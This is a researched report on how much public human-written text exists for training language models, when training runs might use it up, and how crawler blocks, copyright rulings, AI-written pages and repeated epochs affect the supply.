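| Fivefold gain from repetition | 510 |
| Half as many pages, as Google's ordinary search page implies | 153 |
| 2.25 times as many pages, if English is 20% of the web | 689 |
| 640 tokens per page | 112 |

The size of the indexed web matters most because its range spans a factor of 16, compared with 4 for quality and at most 5 for repetition. The choice of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, matters much less. Villalobos and colleagues tried three tokenizers on English web pages and got between 4.2 and 4.4 characters per token, though they got fewer for code and Chinese poetry.

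The last row comes from a discrepancy within the paper. At 4 bytes per token, a page of 7,000 bytes holds 1,750 tokens, but the 1,000 RefinedWeb pages the team used to test tokenizers averaged only 620 to 650 tokens. RefinedWeb leaves out menus, footers and other clutter. The 10–40% figure may already allow for this, in which case no correction is needed. If it allows only for removing bad pages, the stock is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

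FineWeb offers another check on the share of usable text. If 45% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are English, FineWeb without duplicates keeps only 5% to 7% of those roughly 58 trillion tokens. Applying the same share to the whole indexed web, with a threefold gain from repetition, gives an effective stock of about 80 to 105 trillion tokens. This estimate may be too low, because FineWeb's makers deliberately kept many duplicates after finding that removing all of them made models worse.

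However, the text Common Crawl has missed may be better than the text it has archived. Ostendorff found that the sites it had covered least were, if anything, the best. GneissWeb's filter kept 20% of the fetched pages at the typical site that Common Crawl had barely crawled, compared with 4% at the typical site it had crawled almost completely. Ostendorff estimates that a single crawl missed about 58 million good pages, or roughly 58 billion tokens, at addresses Common Crawl already knew. Across more than 100 crawls, that would come to 6 trillion tokens, but many of the missing pages are probably the same from one crawl to the next.

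An estimate of 300 trillion tokens is reasonable, but the checks on page length, duplicates and Google's page counts all suggest a lower figure, so the estimate is probably somewhat more likely to be too high than too low.

### Other estimates and actual datasets

Educating Silicon estimated that the web holds 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and that public text of all kinds totals at most 100 to 200 trillion. Neither figure includes a separate allowance for repetition, so both should be compared with the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens behind Epoch AI's estimate, with which they agree well.

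The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The blog's author calls the reasoning about pages outside Common Crawl "extremely crude", and the estimate for pages inside Common Crawl relies on the version of FineWeb that still contains duplicates.

The blog post is more useful on sources other than web pages, where the arithmetic is simpler. About 180 million different books exist, many of them never digitized, and at 90,000 words each they would hold 21 trillion tokens. Scientific papers add about 1 trillion, US federal court documents 2.7 trillion and public code 0.8 trillion. Together these sources hold about 26 trillion tokens, so any higher estimate depends mainly on the web.

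The largest publicly downloadable datasets are much smaller than either estimate of the stock. RedPajama-V2, which Nait Saada and colleagues used as their example of low-quality text, has 32 trillion tokens in several languages. FineWeb has grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Nemotron-CC has 7 trillion, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

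Collections limited to text that is out of copyright or openly licensed are even smaller. *Under the Influence* (2026) puts Common Corpus, which covers many languages, at 2 trillion tokens. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of 8 terabytes, which is also about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token.

| Dataset | Tokens (trillions) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 | 32 | Web text in several languages, including many poor pages |
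| FineWeb | 18.5 | Filtered English web text, with many duplicates |
| Nemotron-CC | 7 | Filtered text, mainly from Common Crawl |
| Common Corpus | 2 | Openly licensed or out of copyright, many languages |
| Common Pile | about 2 | Openly licensed or out of copyright |
| German Commons | 0.15 | Openly licensed German text |

These sizes can't confirm the estimate of 300 trillion, because nearly all the web text in them comes from Common Crawl. They do show that turning raw pages into usable text discards most of the tokens. Without duplicates, the best-known filtered English dataset would have only a few trillion tokens, out of about 130 trillion in the archive it came from. Search companies and some AI developers run their own crawlers and may hold much more text, but they don't publish the totals.

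The stock is also very unevenly divided between languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites mC4, a web dataset covering 101 languages, which has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. Even a large error in the estimate of the global total would make no practical difference for Javanese.

Nobody appears to have revised the 2024 figure. Epoch AI's page had no update as of May 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on the same study for its projection that developers could use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The report also mentions that leading researchers say high-quality text has already run out, but it gives no new count.

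A new count would also have to separate human writing from machine writing, which Google's index does not do. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the company Graphite that found AI had generated more than half of newly published online content from January 2025. Most of the text behind the 2024 estimate is older than that, so the estimate changes little. But the number of web pages can now grow much faster than the amount of human writing.

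## When would training use all of that text?

Villalobos and colleagues projected the year in which the dataset for a single training run would be as large as the effective stock, which they estimated at 300 trillion tokens, if datasets kept growing as they had been. Their median was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The dataset sizes that developers have disclosed since then suggest that 2028 may be a little early, but the developers of the strongest models don't publish theirs.

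### How the forecast projects demand

The forecast combines two projections. For the first, Villalobos and colleagues took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and fitted a trend to the size of their datasets. The datasets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest ones in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so the trend is

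D = 10 trillion × 2.4^(years since 2024)

This gives 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 332 trillion in 2028 and more than 1,000 trillion by the end of the decade.

A trend like this can't continue unless developers can pay for the computing power, so the second projection starts from compute. A compute-optimal model has about 20 tokens per parameter, which means that N = D/20. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, or

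D = √(20C/6)

The formula makes the amount of data grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for only ten times the data. The team estimated that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, whose makers had not published their dataset sizes, each took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At that level of compute, the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens, close to the largest datasets that other developers had disclosed. For future years, the team used an earlier projection of the largest training runs, which accounts for limits on hardware and spending.

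The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when growth in the compute-based one begins to slow. The combined forecast weights them equally by averaging their probabilities, not their dataset sizes. If one projection gives a 40% chance that datasets will still be below 300 trillion tokens in a certain year, and the other gives 60%, the combined forecast gives 50%.

The stock also grows, by an assumed 0% to 10% a year, and reaches about 400 trillion tokens by the time training would use all of it. A compute-optimal model trained on that much text would have 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the compute estimated for GPT-4.

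Because demand is growing this fast, the size of the stock has little effect on the date. The 90% interval for the stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but going from one end to the other changes the date by only about two and a half years. Uncertainty in the growth rate matters about as much. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, datasets would reach 300 trillion in about three years at the highest growth rate in the range and about five and a half years at the lowest.

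### How overtraining moves the date

The headline forecast assumes that developers train their models compute-optimally. Many don't, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The team worked out how far a company should go if it wants the highest profit from a fixed compute budget, C₀:

C₀ = 6ND + 2NI

I is the number of tokens the model processes for its users, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. A smaller model lowers the second term and leaves more compute to train on more data or serve more users. In this calculation, demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price.

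The best policy depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. When demand was only slightly sensitive to price, the best policy was close to compute-optimal. With more price-sensitive customers, it was about 5x overtraining. When customers responded strongly to both price and quality, it was about 100x overtraining at the scale of GPT-4, and more for larger budgets. Nobody had measured these sensitivities, so the calculation shows only that a wide range of policies could make commercial sense.

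| Training policy | Tokens per parameter | Compute needed to use 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 5x overtraining | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 100x overtraining | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

The years come from the team, while the compute figures come from the formula with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens. The team's published figures, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for compute-optimal training and 6 × 10²⁷ for 5x, are somewhat higher because the team allowed the stock to grow.

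Villalobos and colleagues considered overtraining by 5x a reasonable choice. Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by about 10x and the 8-billion-parameter version by close to 100x, using 15 trillion tokens for each. Developers usually reserve the most overtraining for small models. At 100x, a model trained on the whole stock of text would have only 150 billion parameters, and a company that wanted the most capable model for its money would make it larger.

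### Have datasets grown as fast as the trend?

Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If training sets grew 2.4 times a year from there, they would reach 36 trillion tokens in spring 2025 and about 86 trillion in spring 2026. The online *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which quotes developers' own statements, lists several comparable figures from later in 2024, including 18 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 14.8 trillion for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and 12 trillion for a small IBM model, Granite 3.0.

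In April 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including tokens from images and video. Both were in line with the trend. Other developers used much less. Kimi K2, released that July, was trained on about 15.5 trillion.

Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K2.5, is one of the few 2026 models with a published training token count. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5* (2026), the developers continued training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. That brings the total to about 30 trillion.

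| Year | Trend from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 | Trend from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 | Disclosed examples (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 15 | Llama 3: 15; Qwen2.5: 18; DeepSeek-V3: 14.8 |
| 2025 | 24 | 36 | Qwen3: 36; Llama 4 Scout: about 40; Kimi K2: 15.5 |
| 2026 | 58 | 86 | Kimi K2.5: about 30 |

The 2026 figure is about half of what the lower trend implies and a third of what the higher one implies. One model is weak evidence of a slowdown, particularly because Moonshot has less compute than the largest American companies, but it does count against an even faster trend. Epoch AI estimates on its page about dataset sizes that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would have become about 205 trillion by 2026, far more than any figure in the table.

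### What the compute of recent models implies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't say how much text they train on. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute to train. These included some that were among the most capable in the world when they came out. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

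With this limit on C, the formula gives a limit on the data for any chosen ratio of tokens to parameters. The table also includes Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Training policy | Tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 18 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5x overtraining | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
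| 100x overtraining | 183 trillion | 408 trillion |

A compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 6% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens, and a model overtrained by 5x would use about 14%. Even a model overtrained by 100x would use well under the full stock. So most of the 2026 Claude models probably used far less than all of it.

They also used much less compute than the forecast implied. A compute-optimal model on the trend for 2026, with 58 to 86 trillion tokens, would need 1 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least ten times Kaplan's figure. Grok 4 is closer, with between a quarter and a half of the compute needed.

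Anthropic could have afforded larger training runs. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 to $3 an hour, that is $140 million to $210 million, or about 2% of the quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, running experiments, generating data and training other models. A forecast can therefore overstate the demand for text if it assumes that a company's growing compute goes into ever larger single runs.

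The word "most" is an important qualification in Kaplan's statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion of the figure on the forum LessWrong. The commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that the company's next large run, postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, a compute-optimal model would need about 71 trillion tokens, and one overtrained by 5x would need about 158 trillion.

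### Why the real datasets could be larger or smaller

The biggest problem with inferring data from compute is that many recent models are sparse. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can have far more parameters than you would infer from its compute. The model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. For such models, the N in C = 6ND is the number of active parameters, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter may no longer apply, because it came from models that use all their parameters for every token.

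DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training looks almost exactly compute-optimal at 22 tokens per total parameter, but like 20x overtraining at 400 per active parameter. It took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for which the formula predicts 3.3 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the actual number.

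A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at DeepSeek-V3's ratio of tokens to active parameters would use about 82 trillion tokens. This is close to the 86 trillion forecast by the dataset trend, so a model could match the forecast while staying under Kaplan's figure. Nesov guesses that the best ratio for sparse models like Claude is lower, at 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, which implies 32 to 45 trillion tokens with the same compute. Anthropic has not confirmed the ratio or that Claude is sparse.

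Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses a lot of compute but very little of the public stock of text. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Most of the text involved is the model's own output. According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ figure includes compute spent on reinforcement learning. If half of a model's compute went to this stage, its dataset would be smaller than the table suggests by a factor of √2, and the compute-optimal figure would fall from 18 trillion tokens to 13 trillion.

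Disclosed token counts can overstate how much of the stock of public human text a model used. Kimi K2.5's second 15 trillion tokens include images, and some developers add text generated by other models. The count also rises when a developer uses the same text twice. Microsoft, for instance, reported that it pretrained Phi-4 "for approximately 10T tokens", which is the length of the training run, not the size of the dataset.

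The 300 trillion tokens also include repeats, and only about 100 trillion of them are unique. A dataset of 36 trillion tokens with no repeats would be 12% of the full figure but about a third of the world's unique usable public text. Some checks suggest that the stock, including repeats, is near 100 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion. If so, the same dataset would contain about as much unique text as there is, and some developers may already be close to the limit.

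The evidence supports only a rough update to the date. Suppose the largest datasets at the end of 2026 contain about 40 trillion tokens. If they grow by 2.4 times a year from then on, they will reach 300 trillion in early 2029. If growth has slowed to 1.5 times a year, they will reach it in late 2031. If some undisclosed dataset already has 82 trillion tokens, it would reach 300 trillion in mid-2028 at the faster rate. All three dates are within the original range of 2026 to 2032. The scenario in which heavy overtraining used the whole stock in 2025 looks wrong for every model with a published dataset size.

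### Why full use is not the end of progress

The forecast describes a single training run whose dataset is as large as the effective stock. Training doesn't use up the text, so other developers can train on it too, and the first developer can reuse it for a better model. After that point, a developer who wants a bigger dataset has to find material outside the public stock, but can also improve the model in other ways. Making the model larger would help for a while. Villalobos and colleagues expected new sources of data and more efficient training to sustain progress beyond that, and did not claim that it would stop in 2028.

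Models may also keep improving without any training run ever using all the text. The good pages a developer hasn't yet collected tend to be harder to find or to get permission for, and the rest of the web is lower in quality. As text gets more expensive, a company has more reason to spend its money on something else. Kaplan says improvements in algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capabilities. If that continues, developers may be able to build better models without much larger datasets.

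Recent results at OpenAI are consistent with this. The company published the loss of 13 of its models on code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI doesn't disclose its dataset sizes, so it may have used much more data to achieve this, and results on one company's code may not hold for general text. But a shortage of text had evidently not halted this kind of training by late 2026.

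## Which data can developers still obtain?

The forecasts count text that exists on the public web, but developers also need access to that text and usually want it to be written by people. Since 2023, many website owners have barred AI companies from their sites, authors and publishers have sued the companies, and language models have written a growing share of new pages. So far, these changes have put only a small part of the total text out of reach, but that part includes much of the best journalism and educational writing. Other kinds of data appear to exist in enormous quantities, but most are hard to use.

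### Which websites block AI crawlers?

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. Website owners can list the crawlers they don't want, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, carried out the best-known audit of these files. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains behind three popular training datasets: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest suppliers of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The team used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

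| Share of tokens from sites that fully block an AI crawler | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entire datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest domains | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | nearly 45% |

The team counted a site as restricted if it blocked any one of seven organizations, so each developer faced fewer blocks than the table suggests. Among C4's largest domains, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. Sites whose terms of service restrict how others use their data supplied far more, between 45% and 55% of all tokens, but most crawlers ignore such terms.

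The group appears not to have repeated its audit. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews later research, including one study that followed popular sites over time and found that blocks surged at first and then grew more slowly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% of these sites blocked GPTBot, but 25.2% of the top thousand did. Among news outlets, 55% of those rated high for factual accuracy blocked it, compared with under 4% of those rated low.

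Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Over 20% of the tokens that Common Crawl gathered for it before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl. But the quality of newly crawled text has not fallen. By the dataset's own measure, 9.7% of the tokens collected since 2022 were educational enough to include, up from 8.3% before.

Blocks have little effect on when training would use up the stock of text. If datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, losing 7% of the text brings that date forward by about a month, and losing a third brings it forward by less than six months. Blocks mainly keep developers from getting new text. Developers still have the copies they already hold, so blocks hurt newcomers more than companies with large archives.

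### Do the blocks work?

Some sites now block crawlers instead of relying on robots.txt. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from September 15 the company would, by default, block training crawlers on new customers' pages with ads. Search crawlers could still visit, but those that also collect pages for training, such as Google's, would count as training crawlers.

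HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* compares 10,894 popular sites and news publishers in July 2026 with the same sites on the day after the change. HasData sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in the subject, but its method is clear. The share of sites whose robots.txt file banned at least one AI crawler fell from 15.2% to 13.0%, mostly because Cloudflare had withdrawn an older feature that wrote such bans for its customers.

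Actual blocking by news publishers increased. HasData requested pages from the same address both as an ordinary browser and as GPTBot. The browser requests succeeded at about 83% of publishers in both months, while the success rate of the GPTBot requests fell from 54.2% to 47.2%. Most of the publishers that had started blocking GPTBot did not use Cloudflare, so its new default explains little of the change. A few sites may also have refused the GPTBot requests because they could tell the requests didn't come from OpenAI.

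About 40% of the sites that banned GPTBot in July still served it a page, so their bans worked only if the crawler complied. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies that found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers* cites one of those studies as finding that some AI crawlers rarely check the file. The article also describes a lawsuit in which Reddit accuses Anthropic of accessing its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped.

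### What have the courts decided?

US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's permission under a doctrine called fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that it is still an open question whether fair use covers training language models.

The most important ruling on books so far came in June 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic. According to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on AI companies' bulk purchases of used books, the judge held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, but had infringed copyright by downloading about 7 million pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement in a US copyright case, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026.

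Another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case the same month. Each decision depended on the evidence in that case, so other developers can't be sure of the same result (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*).

In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, an AI company that had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to build a competing research tool. According to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the court held that copyright protects these summaries. It also rejected the fair use defense. Madigan (2026) considers this rejection a bad sign for developers of language models in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content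 Fight* reports that the court stressed the case was not about generative AI.

Another case, against OpenAI in New York, depends partly on whether developers could pay for what they use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that robust markets for training licenses already exist. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) replied that licensing is impossible at the scale of the internet.

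Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, Bild, Le Monde and several other newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers but block its rivals', and they attribute this to licensing deals. A large publisher can negotiate such a deal, but the indexed web has around 250 billion pages with millions of owners. At one cent a page, the licenses would cost only $2.5 billion, but finding all the owners and reaching agreement with them would be much harder than paying. Licensing therefore gives rich developers some high-quality text that others can't get, but only a small part of the web.

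### How much of the newer web did language models write?

Many of the new pages that developers can collect freely appear to have been written or edited with AI. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (August 2026) tested 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, 10,000 from each of 49 crawls since January 2021. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

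Pew's detector, Open Pangram, is a small language model trained on labeled examples to tell human text from machine text. It gives each page a score from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and Pew counted pages that scored at least 0.2. Some detectors, such as Binoculars, need no labeled examples. They measure how predictable a passage is to language models, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

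Neither kind of detector is reliable enough to judge a single page. Pew Research Center's results agreed with those of Pangram's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 90%.

Researchers can still estimate the overall share if they know how often the detector is wrong. Let f be the share of pages it flags, e the share of human pages it flags by mistake, and s the share of machine-written pages it catches. The true share is then

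p = (f − e)/(s − e)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages in many languages. They measured e on pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost none of the web, and s on collections of known machine text. For Open Pangram on English pages, e was 4.5% and s was about 72.5%. If Open Pangram flags 27% of English pages, the true share of machine-written pages is about 33%.

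An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

The English figure is more than three times Pew's 10%, and the correction explains only a little of the gap. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that error rate and the same s, the formula raises Pew's 10% to 13%. Two other differences probably explain more of the gap. Pew had fewer false alarms, so it evidently used a stricter cutoff and must have missed more machine text. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of Common Crawl's captures. Pew's 10% is therefore best treated as a lower bound,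 and roughly a quarter to a third is plausible for English pages of reasonable length.

The estimate for other languages is much weaker. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the machine-written text in non-English tests, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the tests didn't cover. Most of the test texts came from 2023 models, and text from newer models may be harder to detect.

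The share is higher among newly published pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, a detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The team tested only paragraphs of at least 100 words, because detectors do badly on short passages.

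Developers can avoid much of this machine-written text. Older crawls contain almost none, and Visokay and colleagues found that it is less common on the sites developers tend to value most. It appeared on about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov domains, and on 11.6% of pages on the most widely linked sites, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. These figures don't show whether machine-written pages harm the models trained on them.

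### Are people writing less in public?

Chatbots can also reduce the supply of new text by giving people less reason to write it. The clearest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the comparison sites.

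Posting on Stack Overflow fell more for the most popular programming languages. Users' ratings of the remaining posts changed little, so the site had not simply lost its worst questions. Programmers presumably now ask a chatbot many of the missing questions, and only its developer sees the exchange. Stack Overflow sells AI developers access to its archive of more than 83 million questions and answers, but a license doesn't make up for the drop in new posts.

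This is one site in a field where chatbots are unusually good, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of writing.

### Why is Chinese text scarcer than English?

The amount of available text also differs greatly between languages, which a global total does not show. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the internet survey company W3Techs that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese.

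If 1.3% of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens are Chinese, that is about 6.6 trillion tokens, or 1.3 trillion after keeping the best fifth. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The comparison is very rough, because W3Techs's 1.3% is a share of websites, not words, and a few huge Chinese sites could hold a disproportionate amount of text. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers must get much of their training text from other languages.

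A lot of Chinese writing is also in apps that outsiders can't search. Stan reports that WeChat, a messaging and publishing app, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share data with other developers, and that Chinese publishers have also begun to ban AI training. The companies that own these apps have an advantage over the rest of the country's AI industry.

In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 in fields such as manufacturing, energy, health care, finance and agriculture. These datasets would mainly improve coverage. Models could learn from them about industrial processes that nobody describes online, but the plan is unlikely to add trillions of tokens of general Chinese prose. Many smaller languages are much worse off than Chinese.

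### How much could other sources add?

The table gives rough sizes for the main alternatives before filtering. For comparison, the indexed web has about 510 trillion unfiltered tokens.

| Source | Size (trillion tokens) | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 21 | Copyright, finding copies |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | about 1,000 | Privacy, rival owners, low quality |
| Private messages | about 1,000 | Privacy, rival owners |
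| Images | 300 | Unclear how much they teach a language model |
| Video | 1,350 | Unclear how much it teaches a language model |
| 10 million paid writers | about 90 a year | Cost |

TMTPost, citing the news site 404 Media, reports that AI companies have been buying used books in bulk through ISBNdb, a book database company. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and discard the paper. Orders range from 1,000 to 1 million books, and the buyers seem not to care about subject or price. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year, under the name Project Panama. ISBNdb advertises books printed before 2022 as free of contamination by language models.

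A million books add only about 0.11 trillion tokens, so matching Llama 3's 15 trillion would take about 130 million books. At $10 each, which is also roughly what AI companies have offered one publisher for a permanent license, all of the world's 180 million different books would cost $1.8 billion. Scarcity is a bigger problem than money, because many titles survive in only a few copies, and scanning may destroy some of the last ones. Books are a good source of carefully edited writing, but there are too few of them to keep datasets growing for long.

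**Private messages and closed platforms.** Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Using all of it would delay the point of full use by only about a year and a half. No developer could do so in practice, because the data is split among competing companies. Training on private messages would also gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, and much of the data is probably worse than ordinary web text.

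**Images and video.** The same team estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and its videos to 1,350 trillion. If each of these tokens were as useful as a token of text, adding them to the indexed web would delay full use by a little over a year and a half. That assumption is generous because a video of a street doesn't teach a model much about contract law, although the team cites experiments in which models benefited from training on an even mix of text and another medium. The team concluded that images and video could not prevent a shortage. Scientific data such as genome sequences is far more plentiful, but nobody has shown that it improves a language model's general abilities.

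**Paid experts.** Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That output is optimistic, because few people can compose useful text as fast as they type. At the $0.10 a word that translators charge, a trillion tokens would cost $80 billion, and doctors or mathematicians would charge far more.

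Paying experts makes sense for filling gaps in coverage. At $1 a word, $10 million buys about 12 million tokens, which is negligible compared with the web but could be most of the text on how a specialist works through a particular kind of problem. The large gains in low-resource translation from a few thousand professional translations are encouraging. But it is hard to know which gaps matter and to find enough people with the right knowledge who are willing to write it down.

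## How much does repeating the same text help?

A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text again. Before 2023, most developers of large models made a single pass over their data. In later experiments, repeating text a few times consistently worked nearly as well as using new text, but repeating it dozens of times usually did not. The limit depends on the size of the model, the amount of unique text and how well the training method prevents memorization.

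### Counting repeated text as new text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters for up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, they trained two 8.7-billion-parameter models on 178 billion tokens each. The first model's tokens were all different, while the second model made four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

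To turn such results into a formula, the team assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the one before. With U unique tokens and R epochs, the passes add up to roughly this amount of effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

D′ then replaces D in the general scaling law. The constant R* sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. The team's best fit was 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. D′ never exceeds (1 + R*) × U, or 16.4 times the unique data, however many passes the model makes.

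| Epochs | Effective data (multiples of the unique data) | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.16 |

The formula discounts surplus parameters in the same way, and they lose value faster than repeated text. The team therefore advised developers with a fixed dataset to increase the number of epochs slightly faster than model size. With 100 million unique tokens, about the amount of Basque or Slovenian text left in one web collection after filtering, reaching the lowest loss took roughly 7,000 times as much compute as training the best single-pass model.

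Computer code can extend the supply of training data further. Models trained on equal parts English and Python did as well on 19 language tasks as models trained on English alone. The team estimated that doubling a dataset by adding code and then repeating it four times would be as good as having eight times as much unique data.

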